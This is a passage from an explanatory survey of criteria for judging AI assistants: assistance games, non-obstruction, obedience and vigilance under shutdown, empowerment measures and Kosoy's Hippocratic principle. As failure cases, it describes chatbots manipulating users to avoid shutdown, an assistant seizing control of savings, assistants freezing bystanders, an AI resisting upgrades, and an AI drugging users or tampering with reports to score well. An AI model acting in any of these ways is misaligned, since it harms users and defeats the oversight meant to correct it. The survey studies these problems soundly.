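These rates leave out constants that can be large. With two buttons and three drinks, if we take the unspecified constant in the general method's bound to be 1, the bound guarantees nothing for more than a hundred million rounds, because it exceeds the number of rounds played. Real pairs might learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

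The guarantees also assume that earlier rounds don't affect what the human wants. Suppose an opponent could study the habits of Ana and her assistant before choosing which drink she wants each morning. The opponent could limit them to succeeding half the time, while the best fixed arrangement would still succeed at least two times in three. The assumption would also fail without an opponent if Ana tired of tea because her assistant kept bringing it.

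### What the human has to do

The human does most of the work. She must know what every combination of actions would be worth to her under every preference. In each round she must use all her past preferences to calculate a plan for both herself and the assistant, then follow her half of it even if the assistant is doing something else. The calculation involves drawing random samples from a distribution with one dimension for every pair of actions. The assistant only has to know its own possible actions and see the rewards, and it can use any learning method that adapts well to change.

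The faster version also requires Ana to signal in code. With two buttons and 10,000 mornings, she would announce a change of plan with a memorised sequence of 27 presses, one each morning, and then spell out the new plan over the next four mornings. Her presses on those 31 mornings would have nothing to do with the drink she wanted.

A boundedly rational person couldn't do these calculations. A phone could do them for her, but she would have to tell it what she wanted every morning, and it could then just order the drink. The theorems show what a pair can achieve when the human also follows an algorithm, so an assistant may still be good even if a real pair falls short of the guarantee.

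### Acting so as to be understood

In some tasks the assistant can learn what the human wants from a single ordinary action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a low shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top.

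A literal robot interprets her action as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the low shape must put her block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape could put it in either place. If the robot starts with a probability b that she wants the low shape, seeing her put a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, this is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have completed the tall shape by putting its own at the side, so she can't get the low shape with either move.

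A pragmatic robot instead assumes that she chose her action to be understood. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have put her block on top without losing any reward, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward, the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The best joint policy then matches the ideal maximiser. In the drinks example, the missing button made this impossible.

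But the human also has to act as the robot expects. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants the low shape. If she wants the tall shape and builds as if she were alone, she puts her block at the side half the time. The pairs then succeed at the rates below.

| | Human acts as if alone | Human acts so as to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

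An evaluator who considered only the best joint result would choose the pragmatic robot, although it does worse with a person who doesn't think about how it will interpret her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what they do. That is true here, since a person can always get the shape she wants, but only after she learns the convention.

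The paper's main results assume a fully rational human. With a noisily rational one, the signal can depend on differences too small for a person to notice. Suppose a correct block is worth 1 point and the robot starts with a 1 per cent belief in the low shape. By the paper's formulas, someone who wants the tall shape then gains less than 0.02 points by putting her block on top. She would need a β of about 270 to act on that difference reliably enough for the robot to understand a block at the side. With a starting belief of 20 per cent, a β of about 2.7 would be enough. The paper tests the method only by calculation, so it doesn't show how well people would pick up the convention.

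### Building houses in Minecraft

In their building game, Laidlaw and colleagues model how people build, then train the assistant to be the best response to that model, so the human doesn't have to follow an algorithm. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so nobody can calculate the best joint policy. The pair earns a point for each correct placement or removal by either player and loses one for each mistake. The researchers measure how much of the house the pair completes, how many blocks the human places or breaks, and how much of the house the assistant builds.

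A realistic model of people was hard to build. Real participants working alone finished 42 per cent of a house in five minutes. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward finished 96 or 97 per cent. One trained only to imitate people, using 18 recorded sessions from five participants, finished 17 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 44 per cent, so the researchers used it to train and compare the assistants.

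| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant trained in the game saved the simulated human 27 per cent of her actions but raised completion by only 2.6 points, which is about the margin of error. With the slower simulated human in the earlier results, a similar assistant raised completion by 9 points and saved 21 per cent of the actions. The faster human could nearly finish the house alone, so the assistant helped her mostly by reducing her work.

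The share built by the assistant is a riskier measure. Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for its own blocks, which raised its share slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself. Counting the human's actions is safer because it includes the blocks she breaks to correct the assistant's mistakes, but it leaves out her movements and her attention to what the assistant does.

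The researchers also tested the assistants with real people, who built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with three different helpers in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant trained in the game than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed that it learned from corrections: after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them. An evaluator can use the expert human helper's score as a practical substitute for the score of the best joint policy, but it may be too low because a better helper may be possible.

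## Leaving the person able to reach their goals

Most of the scores so far require the evaluator to know what the person wants. In 2020 Turner, whose proportional regret we described earlier, proposed a test that needs only a list of goals she might have. An AI passes if switching it on leaves her no worse off, whichever goal on the list she has. He called this condition non-obstruction. Other researchers do without the list and measure how much influence the person's actions have over what happens next, which they call empowerment.

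### No worse off for any goal

Turner imagines a game in which a person first decides whether to switch an AI on. S is a set of goals she might have, and each goal P gives a payoff to every way the game can end. The function pol(P) gives the plan that she would follow if P were her goal. An AI with policy π_AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every P in S,

V_P^pol(P)(on | π_AI) ≥ V_P^pol(P)(off | π_AI).

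The left side is what she can expect with the AI on, if she follows her plan for P and we judge the result by P. The right side is what she can expect with the AI off, under the same conditions. Turner calls these values attainable utilities.

Suppose Ana is choosing among three pension plans, and her goal might be the largest possible pension, early access to her money, or an ethical fund. Left alone, she picks the three plans with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 if she has the first goal, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if she has the second, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 if she has the third. If an AI removes one plan, she picks between the other two in her usual proportions.

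| What Ana might want | Value of each plan | AI off | AI takes the first plan | AI takes the second plan | AI removes the third plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pension | 100, 70, 20 | 69 | 100 | 70 | 81 |
| Early access | 20, 60, 90 | 74 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Ethical fund | 80, 100, 40 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 90 |

The AI that takes the first plan raises Ana's result by 31 points if she wants the largest pension, lowers it by 54 if she wants early access, and makes no difference if she wants an ethical fund. It therefore obstructs her. The other two AIs also obstruct her, because they lower her result if she wants early access. Removing the third plan seemed a modest power when we assumed that Ana wanted the largest pension, but it lowers her result by 24 points if she wants early access.

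An idle AI passes, because it leaves every figure in the "off" column unchanged. Those figures already include Ana's mistakes. Someone who chose perfectly would get 100, 90 and 100, so the idle AI's regret is 31, 16 or 20 depending on the goal, which would count against it in the override test.

Ana's limits also apply when the AI is on. Suppose the AI signs her up for the first plan but lets her switch within a month. If she wants early access, she gets 90 by reading the letter and switching, and 20 otherwise. Because the score depends on how likely she is to use her right to switch, the AI passes for this goal only if she would switch at least 77 per cent of the time.

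The test is stricter than an average, because an AI can raise the person's average result and still fail. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she wants early access and the other two goals are equally likely, the AI that takes the first plan fails even though it raises her expected result from 74 to 83. Turner defines a person's power as her average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution, so an AI that obstructs no goal in S can't reduce her power for any distribution over S.

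### Why Turner wanted the test

An AI is corrigible if we can modify it and it doesn't manipulate us. Turner argues that people want corrigibility mostly as a means to non-obstruction. An AI that hurt one random person a day and otherwise did nothing would be corrigible if it let us shut it off, but nobody would want it. We would welcome an AI that left us better able to pursue almost any goal, even if we couldn't modify it. We want to be able to correct AI systems because we can't be sure in advance whether the ones we build will be harmful or helpful.

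His other reason is that we don't know our own goals well enough to program them. The person's plan depends on her goal, but the AI follows one policy, which can't be tailored to a goal nobody has told it. The AI can therefore protect many goals at once by letting her actions continue to affect what happens. In Turner's example, a person without the AI can choose between donuts and dogs. An AI that always brings about donuts obstructs her if she prefers dogs, and one that always brings about pancakes obstructs her if she prefers donuts or dogs.

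We can detect some manipulation with the same reasoning. If Ana asks an AI which shoes to buy and would end up with blue ones no matter what she liked beforehand, Turner would say the AI has probably manipulated her. Blue shoes are a worse result for some tastes she might have had, so the AI fails. But an AI that worked out Ana's goal and then drugged her into signing up for the best plan would pass, just as it passes the override test.

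### Four objections

Readers objected that "not worse" is a low standard, since a rock meets it. Turner replied that non-obstruction is the weakest of several grades. An AI is aligned with a goal if switching it on makes the person strictly better off by that goal, and maximally aligned if no other policy would do better. An evaluator could use non-obstruction to decide which assistants to allow, then choose among them by how much better off each makes the person. She would still have no grounds to object to a company that charged Ana for an idle assistant, unless she counted the fee as a loss to Ana.

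Another objection is that the test depends on what would happen with the AI off. If people would just switch on a similar one, the two sides of the inequality are nearly the same and almost anything passes. If a dangerous AI is about to arrive anyway, even a very harmful AI might pass. Turner answers that we should limit the comparison to, say, a month, and imagine people pursuing their goals by their own efforts during that time.

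A time limit works better for some decisions than for others. Over the first ten years, Ana's original three plans bring her 40, 65 and 20 points, and she averages 48.5 on her own. An AI that signs her up for the first plan gets her 40, so under a ten-year test it would count as obstructing her, although it gains her 31 points over her lifetime. The time limit also doesn't account for competing tools that Ana already uses. If a free website gets her 80 points, an assistant that gets her 76 is worse for her than the website, but it would help someone who doesn't have the website and gets 69.

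Whether an AI passes depends heavily on the choice of S. If we leave early access out of the table, all three interventions pass. If we include every conceivable goal, no AI passes, because one such goal is that nobody ever switches on an AI. Turner sets aside goals that he considers silly, and he is happy for an AI to obstruct torturers. But someone has to choose which goals count, and a company that wanted approval for its product would choose the goals that the product serves.

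The requirement is especially strict when S contains opposite goals. Suppose S contains both Ana's original values and their negatives, and that alone she gets 69 by the first set and −40 by the second. An AI that settles the outcome itself would have to pick something worth at least 69 by the original values and at most 40. No such outcome exists, so the AI has to let her influence the result. The requirement is also strict for a goal that Ana already achieves very well, because an AI that lowered her score on it by one point would fail, however much it raised her scores on other goals. Turner allows for small losses. The evaluator must then decide how small, and must put different goals on a common scale, which raises the same problem of units as regret does.

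The last objection is that somebody has to specify the function pol, which is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know what Ana wants to apply Turner's test, but does need to know how she would pursue things she may never have wanted. Turner accepts that nobody can work out pol for a real person, and offers the definition as a tool for thinking about AI systems rather than for building them.

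The verdict can depend on what we assume about pol. The AI that always takes the second plan fails because Ana would get 74 by herself if she wanted early access, and the second plan gives her 60. Suppose instead that she chooses out of habit, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 whatever she wants. Alone, she would then get 69, 54 and 82 for the three goals. The second plan is worth 70, 60 and 100, so the same AI passes. The lower an evaluator rates Ana's ability to act on her goals, the more freely an AI may decide for her. Building a person's limits into the baseline protects an idle AI from blame, but it also makes it easier for an AI that takes over to pass.

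### Obedience, vigilance and shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) proved a theorem about non-obstruction for AI systems that people can shut down. In their model, the AI acts, the human sees some of what has happened and may ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides whether to comply. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might persuade a user not to leave or open a new window after she closes the first.

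They define three properties.

- The AI is obedient if it always shuts down when asked, including in situations where the human wouldn't normally ask.
- The human is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
- The AI is cautious if shutting it down leaves the human with an expected value of at least zero, where zero stands for whatever result we regard as neutral.

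An AI that has the first and third properties and makes sure the second holds always leaves the human with an expected value of at least zero. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the human asks the AI to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is acceptable on average.

Carey and Everitt then define non-obstruction for a list of possible changes in the person. Each change gives her a new goal and a new way of behaving, much as pol does. The AI is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, she does at least as well on average as she would if it shut down. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves a vigilant person vigilant. The proof that obedience and ensured vigilance imply non-obstruction follows the reasoning above. For the converse, they show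 that if the AI ever disobeys or lets a necessary request go unmade, they can construct a goal for which that failure does as much harm as we like.

This result partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. It also shows what can be wrong with an AI that merely does the right thing. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if she wanted only for it to obey her, she would get −1 from this chatbot and 0 from one that had shut down.

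Turner compares the AI with never having switched it on, whereas Carey and Everitt compare it with shutting it down after it has already acted. Suppose an assistant moves Ana's savings into an account that only it can operate. She gets 40 while it runs and 10 if it stops, compared with 69 if she had never used it. The assistant passes Carey and Everitt's test because Ana does better with it running than after shutdown, but it fails Turner's because she would have done better without it. Requiring caution as well would rule this assistant out, because if we set zero at the 69 that Ana would have had, shutdown leaves her at −59.

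Vigilance is a lot to ask of a boundedly rational person. Ana must never miss a warning in what she knows, though she doesn't have to know everything. Suppose an assistant gains her 5 points in nine months out of ten and loses her 60 in the tenth unless she stops it. She comes out ahead on average even if she fails to stop it in nearly three quarters of the bad months. But the theorem gives her no guarantee if she could miss even one warning, because it covers goals for which that miss would be disastrous. An evaluator who considered fewer goals could accept a less watchful person.

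Carey and Everitt also point out that vigilance and caution both depend on what the human truly values. A developer who knew those values could build an AI to pursue them. They suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, using tools to inspect the AI's internals for signs of lying, and rewarding actions with small or reversible effects. Nobody has shown that these get close enough to perfect vigilance. Vanessa Kosoy's Hippocratic principle avoids part of the difficulty by judging the AI by the user's own beliefs.

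### Measuring influence instead of goals

Empowerment needs no list of goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define a person's empowerment in a situation s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the situation after those actions, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the actions tells us about where she ends up. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every sequence of actions has a definite result, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach.

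Ana can reach three situations by choosing among three plans, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If an AI removes one plan, her empowerment falls to 1 bit, and if an AI chooses for her, it falls to 0. Adding options doesn't always raise empowerment. Du and colleagues describe a person in a room with four doors. One door is too small for her, and two lead to the same place. A robot meant to empower her should open one of those two and the remaining door, because opening the others wouldn't let her reach anywhere new.

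In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use a measure they call effective empowerment. It replaces the maximum with the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later, summed over time with less weight on later steps. An AI can estimate it by watching the person, without a model of her goals.

They also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward, in the form

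√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is the effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, and e is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward. The result assumes that she is noisily rational, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the situations in the world, that she can eventually reach any of them, and that she cares enough about the distant future. The average includes many goals that nobody has, so it says little about any particular person.

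### Experiments with blocks, landers and kitchens

Du and colleagues first tested empowerment in a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. They compared this assistant with others that inferred her goal from her movements, running 100 trials for each arrangement. The table shows the results when she started in the centre with a block on each side.

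| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred a goal sometimes pushed a block onto the place she was trying to reach. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed stuck. The empowering assistant always got her out but took longer. Inferring the goal was better when the assistant had a short and correct list of goals.

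They then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player shared the controls with an AI copilot that couldn't see the flags. The copilot's reward was the ordinary score for a safe landing plus a weighted bonus for empowerment. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers used a rough substitute. They simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points varied.

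A simulated pilot that pressed the wrong control 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of games when flying alone. An ordinary copilot reduced this to 8.5 per cent, while one with the empowerment bonus raised it to 30.7 per cent. For a simulated pilot that often repeated its last action, either copilot raised the success rate from 11.9 per cent to about 38 per cent. The researchers tried a range of weights for the bonus and reported the best.

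Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowering one, a highly significant difference. The bonus therefore improved the copilot, but we can't tell how much either copilot helped people compared with playing alone, because the paper doesn't compare the assisted scores with those from the 25 practice games participants had played by themselves. Participants also rated their control higher with the empowering copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

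When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can reach far more places from the air than from the ground. In an example from Myers and colleagues, a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them for that reason. People often give up other options to pursue a goal, and an assistant that optimizes only for empowerment treats this as a loss.

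Myers and colleagues found that in harder settings, with more blocks in the grid, the rough substitute did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Their own method, which trains a neural network to estimate effective empowerment, did much better. They also tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
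|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. An assistant trained to finish soups would probably have gone to the fuller pot. Following the cook's lead gave her choice more influence. No real people took part, and the assistant was compared with a random assistant rather than with the cook working alone. In the cramped kitchen, an assistant that tried to infer the reward did far worse than the random one.

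### An assistant that stops at the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues reason that a person has little influence while she types what anyone could have guessed, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop when there is a real decision to make.

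To train one, they took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and asked a language model how probable the next stretch of code was. They kept the longest stretch that satisfied

−log π̂(next i words | the program so far) < η,

where π̂ is the language model's probability, i is the length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and η is a threshold. The assistant then learned to write that stretch and no more. With logarithms to base 2, a threshold of 0.32 keeps adding code while the whole stretch has a probability above 80 per cent, and a threshold of 4 lets it fall to about 6 per cent. No one had to rate the suggestions or tell the assistant what a program was for.

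In tests on 554 programming problems, a larger language model played the human, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. It solved more problems with the new assistants than with any of the alternatives, and with the smallest assistant its success rate was more than double that with the best alternative. The researchers also used a score that is zero for a wrong program and, for a correct one, falls as the human reads and writes more. A correct program scores 0.82 out of 1 if the human reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200. The new assistants also had the highest scores on this measure.

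Eighteen programmers then tried one of these assistants and an ordinary one limited to 20 tokens at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Empowering assistant | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

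The empowering assistant did better by a statistically significant margin on every row except the second, and the researchers attribute this to it stopping its suggestions at the right point. But people accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the ordinary assistant, so its higher acceptance rate comes from making fewer bad suggestions rather than more good ones. The researchers don't report whether people wrote better programs with it. People first worked for 25 minutes without help, but the study compares only the two assistants, so we can't calculate the gain over working alone.

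The method can also lead an assistant to make people's mistakes for them, because many mistakes are predictable. If nearly everyone overlooks distant pension payments and picks the second plan, an assistant trained on their choices would fill in the second plan as the obvious next step. This would save Ana some typing but take away her chance to think again. Ellis and colleagues tested the method only on programming contests, where an error soon shows up when the program fails.

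### More options for someone who chooses badly

Ana's pension shows how much empowerment and benefit can differ. She wants the largest pension in each row below. The fraudulent plan is worth −300, and we assume she picks it 5 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses as before.

| What the assistant does | Value to Ana | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 1.58 bits | 1.49 bits |
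| Explains the plans | 80 | 1.58 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Removes the third plan | 81 | 1 bit | 0.95 bits |
| Adds a fraudulent fourth plan | 51 | 2 bits | 1.70 bits |

The assistant that exposes her to fraud gets the best score on both measures of empowerment, which record whether her actions make a difference but not whether it is the difference she wanted. The explanation doesn't raise the assistant's score on the first measure, because she could already have picked any plan, and it lowers the score on the second, because it makes her choice easier to predict. If she learned to take the best plan every time, her effective empowerment for this choice would be 0.

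More options don't always help someone who chooses badly, and the case for offering them depends on our not knowing the person's goal. Removing the third plan gains Ana 12 points if she wants the largest pension and loses her 24 if she wants early access. If those are her only possible goals, removing the plan raises her expected result when the chance that she wants early access is below about 34 per cent. An evaluator can approve the shorter list if fairly sure of Ana's goal, but should prefer the longer one if they have no idea what it is. Non-obstruction handles the fraudulent plan better than empowerment does because it takes into account what Ana would do with the extra option, but it needs a model of her choices, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

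### What happens to everyone else

An assistant that gives one person more influence can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids, where the two people walked towards goals that kept moving. The assistant was trained to help only the user. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

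| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a large difference for the stronger assistants but little for the weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, so it freezes her whenever she comes near the user. The empowering assistant expects her to move at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has less reason to stop her. In other layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there.

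These percentages depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant left the box alone, since moving it did nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission, because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant at all, so measured against that baseline, the trained assistant did her no harm.

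An evaluator could protect bystanders by adding their goals to Turner's set S, each with the bystander's own way of pursuing it. But people compete. Suppose Ana and a neighbour both want the last appointment with a pension adviser, and each would get it half the time. Any assistant that improves Ana's chances reduces the neighbour's by the same amount, so an assistant passes only if it doesn't help her get the appointment.

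As a compromise, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The researchers weighted both people equally and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

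## No worse by the user's own beliefs

Carey and Everitt's guarantee depends on what the person truly values, which an evaluator can't look up. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, proposed in 2021, relies instead on what the user believes. Informally, an AI shouldn't make things worse, on average and by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. Kosoy's practical argument for the principle is that a user who has such an AI can either run it or keep looking for a better design. Under the principle, the user expects running it to go at least as well as continuing to look, and so has no reason to wait.

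The comparison therefore includes whatever the user would have done without the assistant, such as using a free website she knows is better.

### Why gains can't pay for losses

Kosoy assumes that the user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step, the AI either acts or hands control to the user. The condition is that, for every T,

E_{υ∼ζ} [ ( E[V_υ(T) | π^u_υ, μ_υ] − E[V_υ(T) | π^a, μ_υ] )⁺ ] ≤ ε.

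- υ is a possible universe, including a possible version of the user, and ζ gives the probability that the AI assigns to each universe at the start.
- π^u_υ is the user's policy in universe υ, and μ_υ describes how the world responds to actions there.
- π^a is the AI's policy. It is the same in every universe, because the AI doesn't know which one it is in.
- T is the event at which we measure the result, such as the end of the year. It must happen eventually, whatever anyone does.
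- V_υ(T) is the value of the situation at that point, as the user sees it.
- (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.
- ε is a small tolerance.

The inner difference is how much the user loses in one universe when the AI acts. Suppose two versions of the user are equally likely, and the AI would leave one 20 points better off and the other 10 points worse off. The average gain is 5. But the positive part turns the first user's loss of −20 into 0, so the measured loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The AI fails unless ε is at least 5.

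Turner's non-obstruction ruled out the AI that always took the first pension plan, because it left Ana 54 points worse off if she wanted early access. Kosoy's condition weights that loss by how likely that goal is. The weighted loss is 5.4 points if the chance is 10 per cent and 0.54 points if it is 1 per cent. A tolerance of 1 point would allow the smaller loss.

Luck within a universe still averages out. Suppose Ana can take a guaranteed 60 or toss a coin for 150 or nothing, and she values the toss at 75. An AI that makes her toss the coin passes the test, even though she ends up with nothing half the time.

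Kosoy argues that the positive part also discourages an AI from resisting changes to its design. An AI that merely maximised the expected result might resist an upgrade because resisting looked good on balance. A Hippocratic AI could resist only if it was highly confident that resisting would do no harm. This guarantee depends on the AI having sound information about the user's behaviour and preferences. Kosoy doesn't claim that it holds for an AI with arbitrary flaws, since any such guarantee has to assume that some part of the design is sound.

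An AI that always hands control back to the user satisfies the condition. In every universe, she then does exactly what she would have done alone, so the two expected values are equal and the measured loss is 0. This holds however badly she chooses, and even if the AI knows nothing about which universe it is in, because she follows her own policy.

### Short takeovers

To show that an AI could satisfy the condition and still be useful, Kosoy outlined a protocol for tasks that either succeed or fail.

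1. The user regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail, and when, if she carries on alone.
2. At first, the AI mostly leaves her in control. By watching her, it learns what she tends to do and how her reports change afterwards.
3. Once it can predict both well, it takes over for a short time, say an hour. It draws several courses of action from those she might have followed in that hour, and takes the one that it expects to lead to the most hopeful report.
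4. At the end of the hour she reports again, and the AI either hands back control or repeats the process.

The third step is a form of quantilisation, which means choosing from the best-rated portion of the actions someone might take rather than searching for the single best-rated one. This matters because some actions improve the report without improving the user's chances. For example, the AI might drug her to make her optimistic, or tamper with the form. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failing the task.

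Suppose the user is 99 per cent sure that she won't fail within the next hour, and her confidence is justified. Her own behaviour then leads to a harmful action at most 1 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the AI rates that action above all others. An AI that took the best-rated action would choose it every time, but one that draws five samples from her behaviour would choose it only if it is among them, which has a probability of at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent.

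If the AI chooses at random from the best-rated fraction φ of the user's behaviour, no action becomes more than 1/φ times as likely as it is in the user's own behaviour. A harm that has probability δ for the user therefore has probability at most δ/φ for the AI. If δ is 1 per cent and φ is one fifth, the limit is 5 per cent. A more selective AI uses a smaller φ, which raises the limit.

The AI must improve the user's chance of success enough in the harmless cases to make up for the extra risk. If she has a 30 per cent chance of success alone and a harmful hour would reduce it to zero, her chance after a harmless hour is 30.3 per cent. A takeover must raise that to about 31.5 per cent to break even. Over eight such hours, the chance of harm could reach 33 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if she worked alone, so each takeover must improve her chance enough to offset the risk it adds.

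Kosoy keeps the takeovers short because people mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail. If the user has a 90 per cent chance of failing eventually, the limit δ/φ exceeds 100 per cent for the task as a whole, so it guarantees nothing. Many of the courses of action that end in a hopeful report might have corrupted that report. But the user probably doesn't expect to fail in the next hour, so a better report at the end of that hour is likely to be genuine.

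The drawback is that the AI can seldom take steps that the user would hardly ever take. If she would take a clever step in one hour out of 10,000, it will appear among five samples in only about one takeover in 2,000. Kosoy regards quantilisation as proof that the condition can be met, and expects that other methods might do better.

She later added a note saying she no longer thought the outline was entirely right and pointing to a better version. Her overview *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* describes a newer proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them.

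### Moves that look bad to the user

One reader objected that the AI could reach good results only through situations the user already recognises as good. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves many people think are bad.

We might answer that the user is good at evaluating moves and bad at searching for them, so she can leave the search to the AI. Kosoy points out that this doesn't cover cases where the user evaluates badly. Kosoy prefers to treat the user as good at both, but without some of the AI's actions and information. A player who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game can be confident in it without understanding why it works.

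In chess, the assistant would use each short takeover to aim for a position that the user rates highly but would need luck to reach by herself. This would lead to much better play than hers, though worse than a program that simply tried to win. Kosoy thinks this might be good enough.

Her reply works for a user who lacks information, but a boundedly rational user may also misjudge the information she has. When Ana is short-sighted, she values the three pension plans at 40, 65 and 20 instead of 100, 70 and 20, so by her own estimate she gets 48.5 when she chooses alone. An assistant that signs her up for the first plan lowers this to 40 and fails Kosoy's condition, while one that signs her up for the second raises it to 65 and passes.

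The table shows what happens if an assistant draws samples from Ana's usual choices and takes the plan she rates highest.

| Samples | Value by short-sighted Ana's estimate | True value to her | True value if she rated the plans correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as Ana alone) | 48.5 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 74.3 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 94.9 |
| Very many | 65 | 70 | 100 |

With two samples, the assistant helps her even though she rates the plans wrongly, because it avoids the third plan. With more samples, her estimate keeps rising while the true value falls. If the second plan were really worth 66, she would get 67 alone, so an assistant that always took the second plan would harm her while appearing to gain her 16.5 points. Later trials with real people provide evidence that users misjudge whether an AI has helped them.

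Kosoy's overview is fairly optimistic about such mistakes. It argues that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it changes what they do unless the mistake is too minor to be worth the effort. An assistant could therefore show Ana the later payments, then sign her up for the first plan once she values it properly. This order seems sensible, but explaining the plans raised her average only from 69 to 80, so some of her mistakes may remain after an explanation. The condition also needs a rule for which beliefs to use. If we use Ana's old beliefs, the explanation leaves her half a point worse off. If we use whatever she believes afterwards, the explanation meets the condition, but flattery could meet it too.

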